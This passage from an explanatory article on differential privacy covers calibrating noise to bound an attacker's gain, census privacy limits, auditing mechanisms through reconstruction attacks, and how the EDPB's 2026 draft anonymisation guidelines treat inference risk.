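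Their formulas let us separate the two effects. Suppose the clinic publishes a total to which each patient contributes a value between 0 and 1, and the attacker considers ten evenly spaced values equally likely.

| Requirement | Bound | Highest ε allowed | Error in the total, 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success at most 20% | 1 − f(κ) | 0.69 | Below 4.3 |
| Success at most 30% | 1 − f(κ) | 1.10 | Below 2.7 |
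| Gain at most 20 points | Exact RAD bound | 4.52 | Below 0.7 |

The last two rows set the same limit, because the attacker starts at 10%. Most of the reduction in noise is therefore real, but it comes from using the exact mechanism and prior, not from subtracting the baseline. Neighbouring candidates differ by only a ninth of the range, so a little noise makes them hard to tell apart, whereas the general bound has to allow for candidates at opposite ends.

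The saving depends on the prior being accurate. If the attacker already knew that Ines's value was either 0 or 1, each equally likely, the gain at ε = 4.52 could reach 45 points instead of 20.

A tighter bound can also reduce the noise needed without changing the assumptions about the attacker. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They required that training raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline, under the add-or-remove relation. With the earlier analysis based on Rényi DP, meeting this requirement took so much noise that accuracy fell to 52%, barely above chance. With their bound from the full trade-off curve, about 20% less noise was enough, and accuracy rose to 70%.

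Both cases had the same limit on risk and the same training method, and differed only in the proof. The models in this study had ε between 1.45 and 3.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the most private one used just 31% more noise than the least private. Accuracy was very sensitive to noise in that range, which explains why a better calculation helped so much. In a similar experiment with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 25 points, accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%.

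The same approach can allow more statistics to be published within a privacy budget. Kulynych and colleagues simulated a service that answers each query with Laplace noise at ε = 0.2. The service could answer 5 queries under the standard calculation and 15 under theirs while keeping an attacker with a baseline success rate of 10% from gaining more than 20 percentage points.

### Four numbers for one census release

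For the 2020 US Census's state-level data (ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), Kulynych and colleagues compared their limits on an attacker's gain with those from older methods.

| What the calculation uses | Baseline | Limit on the gain, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pair (ε, δ) | Worst case | More than 99 |
| Rényi DP | Worst case | 73 |
| The full trade-off curve | Worst case | 52 |
| The full trade-off curve | A disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 | Less than 0.001 |

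All four can be valid because each is an upper limit. If no attack can gain more than 52 points, then none can gain more than 73 or 99. The first three rows describe the same noise and worst case, and differ only in how much of the available information the calculation uses.

Normal noise with μ ≈ 1.41, equivalent to ρ = 1 in zero-concentrated DP, reproduces all three figures. The standard conversion turns ρ = 1 into ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A mechanism with those values of ε and δ could reveal almost any secret, so a limit based on them alone must be close to 100. The Rényi calculation rules out such mechanisms but reduces the output distributions to averages, and its limit is highest for an attacker with a baseline of about 20%. The full curve keeps all the information about the membership test, and its limit is highest at a baseline of about 24%.

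The fourth row concerns whether the attacker can do better than guessing that nobody has the disease. "Yes" becomes the better guess only if an output raises the odds of disease by a factor of about 10,000. With this much noise, such an output would occur only about three times in a billion, even when the person has the disease.

A smaller shift in the odds is much more likely. One time in twenty, the output for a person with the disease could raise the attacker's estimate that they have it from 1 in 10,000 to at least 1 in 360. The attacker would still guess "no", so the gain in accuracy doesn't reflect the change.

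The more cautious figure for the Bureau to publish would be 52 points, because it holds even for attackers nobody has thought of. However, it covers only the state-level statistics. The census release has eight levels, from the whole country down to single blocks, each with its own guarantee. An attacker can combine statistics from different levels, so the limit for the whole release is higher.

### Auditing a mechanism by reconstruction

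Calibration turns a tolerated gain into an amount of noise. An audit runs the calculation the other way, by attacking a finished mechanism, measuring the gain and finding the smallest ε that could have permitted it. For pure DP under the replace-one relation, with m equally likely candidates and exact matching, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that the gain g satisfies

g ≤ ((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + m − 1)) · ((m − 1)/m).

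Solving for ε gives a lower limit,

ε ≥ ln((1 + mg) / (1 − mg/(m − 1))).

Suppose a vendor tells the clinic that its software satisfies ε = 1. The clinic runs an attack with ten candidate codes 1,000 times on the target's record, where it succeeds 35% of the time, and 1,000 times on a stand-in, where it succeeds 10% of the time. The gain of 0.25 corresponds to an ε of at least 1.58. Allowing for sampling error, the clinic can be 95% confident that the gain is at least 0.22 and that ε is at least 1.45. The vendor's claim is almost certainly false, perhaps because the software has a bug.

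If the attack had gained only 0.05, the formula would have given ε ≥ 0.46. That would not confirm the vendor's claim, since a stronger attack might have gained more.

Most earlier audits used membership inference. Some involve training a classifier to distinguish the outputs for two neighbouring datasets, which becomes very slow when a record can take thousands of values. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested their method on such a case, using locations in Porto. They mapped 83 million location reports to 3,052 points on the city centre's road network and assumed every point was equally likely.

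Each person's device randomises its location before sending it, so every dataset contains one record. The audit covered three such mechanisms. Randomised response sends one location, subset selection sends a set of locations that probably includes the true one, and optimal unary encoding sends 3,052 noisy bits, one for each location.

The RAD audit's estimates of ε were closer to the true value than those of LDP Auditor, an existing tool that also relies on exact reconstruction, for every mechanism and setting. Each estimate used a million attacks and was repeated five times. The RAD audit was nearly exact for randomised response and subset selection. For these two mechanisms, LDP Auditor's estimates never exceeded about 12.25, however large the true ε was.

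This comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. LDP Auditor has a ceiling because it uses confidence intervals. Even if a million runs produce no false positives, the true rate could still be a few in a million, so the data can't prove an ε above the ceiling. The RAD audit reports a best estimate with no allowance for chance. It also inverts a formula specific to each mechanism, which requires knowing how the mechanism works. If a bug has turned unary encoding into a different mechanism, that formula no longer applies.

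The formula for an unknown mechanism avoids this problem but can give a much weaker result. The gain against optimal unary encoding never exceeds 0.5, so with 3,052 locations the general formula would never give an ε above about 8. Even the mechanism-specific formula becomes less accurate as the gain levels off, because very different values of ε then produce almost the same gain.

### Mechanisms with the same ε can carry different risks

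In the Porto experiment, optimal unary encoding protected locations better than the other two mechanisms at the same ε. The table gives the highest possible gain in percentage points, calculated from Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' formulas for 3,052 equally likely locations.

| ε | Randomised response | Subset selection | Optimal unary encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 49 | 49 | 31 |
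| 10 | 88 | 88 | 47 |

Subset selection matches unary encoding at ε = 5, where it sends 20 locations at a time. From ε = 8 it sends only one, which makes it identical to randomised response.

The ranking depends on the attacker, though. If the attacker only wants to check a suspicion that someone was at a particular hospital, the same formulas at ε = 5 allow a gain of 49 points against unary encoding but only 4.6 against randomised response. Unary encoding makes it hard to pick the true location out of thousands, because usually either the true bit is 0 or dozens of other bits are also 1. It protects much less against an attacker who needs to look at just one bit. A developer therefore has to decide which attacker matters before choosing a mechanism.

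### What official guidance asks for

Regulators and standards bodies mostly ask whether anyone could identify a person or learn something about them from a release. Kulynych and colleagues point out that ideas such as re-identification and attribute inference appear in ISO/IEC 27559:2022, an international standard on de-identifying data, and in the European Medicines Agency's 2018 guidance on publishing clinical data. The US standards agency NIST has issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226).

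In the European Union, whether data is anonymous has direct legal consequences, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The EU's data protection authorities set out three criteria for anonymity in a 2014 opinion, and according to Kulynych and colleagues, its approach to re-identification also covered inference. In July 2026, the authorities' joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted a draft update, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It will replace the 2014 opinion once it is final, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final text may differ from the draft, which was open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

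The draft refines the three criteria. Under No Record Isolation, the data must not contain a combination of values that is unique to one person. No Linkage concerns whether the data can be connected to information about the same person elsewhere. No Inference requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the publisher has to investigate further, but may still conclude that the data is anonymous.

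The EDPB's discussion of inference covers most of the attacks described so far. Its example of membership inference is working out that someone belongs to a rowing club because their data was in a dataset about its members. For attribute inference, it describes location tracks that reveal where a person lives and works. For reconstruction from published totals, it imagines a company that pays its six engineers a total of €550,000. If five of them form a team whose salaries total €480,000, the sixth earns €70,000.

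The same criterion applies to AI models and synthetic data, because an attacker can query or prompt them using facts already known to the attacker about a person to learn something new. The EDPB refers readers to its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and personal data for attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models.

### Population patterns in the draft guidelines

The EDPB largely agrees with Frank McSherry on whether learning from population patterns violates anyone's privacy. An inference is "specific" if it concerns one identifiable person. To be "meaningful" as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, must rely on the released data, and must not be available from general knowledge or facts about the population at large. If a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often default, and then turns down a new applicant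 with those attributes, the applicant is affected, but the loan records can still be anonymous because the applicant was never in them.

Ideally, the publisher traces how the attacker reaches the conclusion. If that is impossible, as with an opaque model, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, with and without the person's record. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the population and not from the person's data. RAD uses the same counterfactual comparison, but it replaces the record instead of removing it and averages over a prior instead of considering one named person. If the original data no longer exists, the publisher can show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion, much as an imputation attack does.

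However, a low RAD is not enough to satisfy the draft. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against just one person. Because RAD and ReRo average over possible targets, a mechanism that exposes only a few people could score well on both and still fail the legal test. A developer would have to calculate the gain separately for the most exposed people, or use a limit that holds for any target, such as the total variation distance.

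The attacker's confidence also matters in judging anonymity. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker infers salaries in a large organisation but gets only one right, and can't tell which. This does not violate the criterion, because the attacker isn't sure enough about anyone to treat them differently. In another, a manager sees from a staff survey that everyone on the team took part and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, so the manager knows for certain that each member is critical of the company. The manager would probably have guessed the same about any one member without that member's answer, so comparing correct guesses with and without it would show little gain. The EDPB nevertheless says that the results relate to each member individually. Success rates don't reflect this legal difference between certainty about a person and a good guess.

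### No number for an acceptable risk

The draft allows some chance of identifying a person if that chance is "insignificant in reality", taking into account the cost, time and technology that identification would require. It sets no numerical threshold for ε, success or gain, so a developer who wants to calibrate noise to this standard has to choose one and defend it. With the gain of 0.1 in the DP-SGD example, an attacker would have at most about a 20% chance of naming the right diagnosis. Whether that is insignificant depends on what someone could do to Ines with such an unreliable guess.

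Following the judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPB accepts that the same data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. In the terms used here, each recipient has its own κ. In its draft, the EDPB lists neighbours, investigative journalists, rogue employees, intelligence agencies and criminals among those who might matter, and warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive. An assessor who overlooks what one of them knows may wrongly declare the data anonymous. Publishers can avoid that mistake with a simplified assessment, which ignores the differences between recipients and assumes that somebody will use any method that works.

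Anonymity assessments that depend on who receives the data are difficult for genetic data. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that keeping a dataset from the relatives of the people in it does not stop someone else from using the relatives' genetic information to identify those people. The problem resembles the one with Ines and her sister, whose records are not independent.

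Publishers who found their data anonymous under the 2014 opinion don't have to repeat the assessment, but the EDPB recommends checking from time to time whether the data are still anonymous. It expects AI agents to make known attacks easier and to shorten the search for background information. Easier searches raise κ even if the release stays the same, so noise calibrated to an attacker's knowledge in 2026 may be too weak a few years later.
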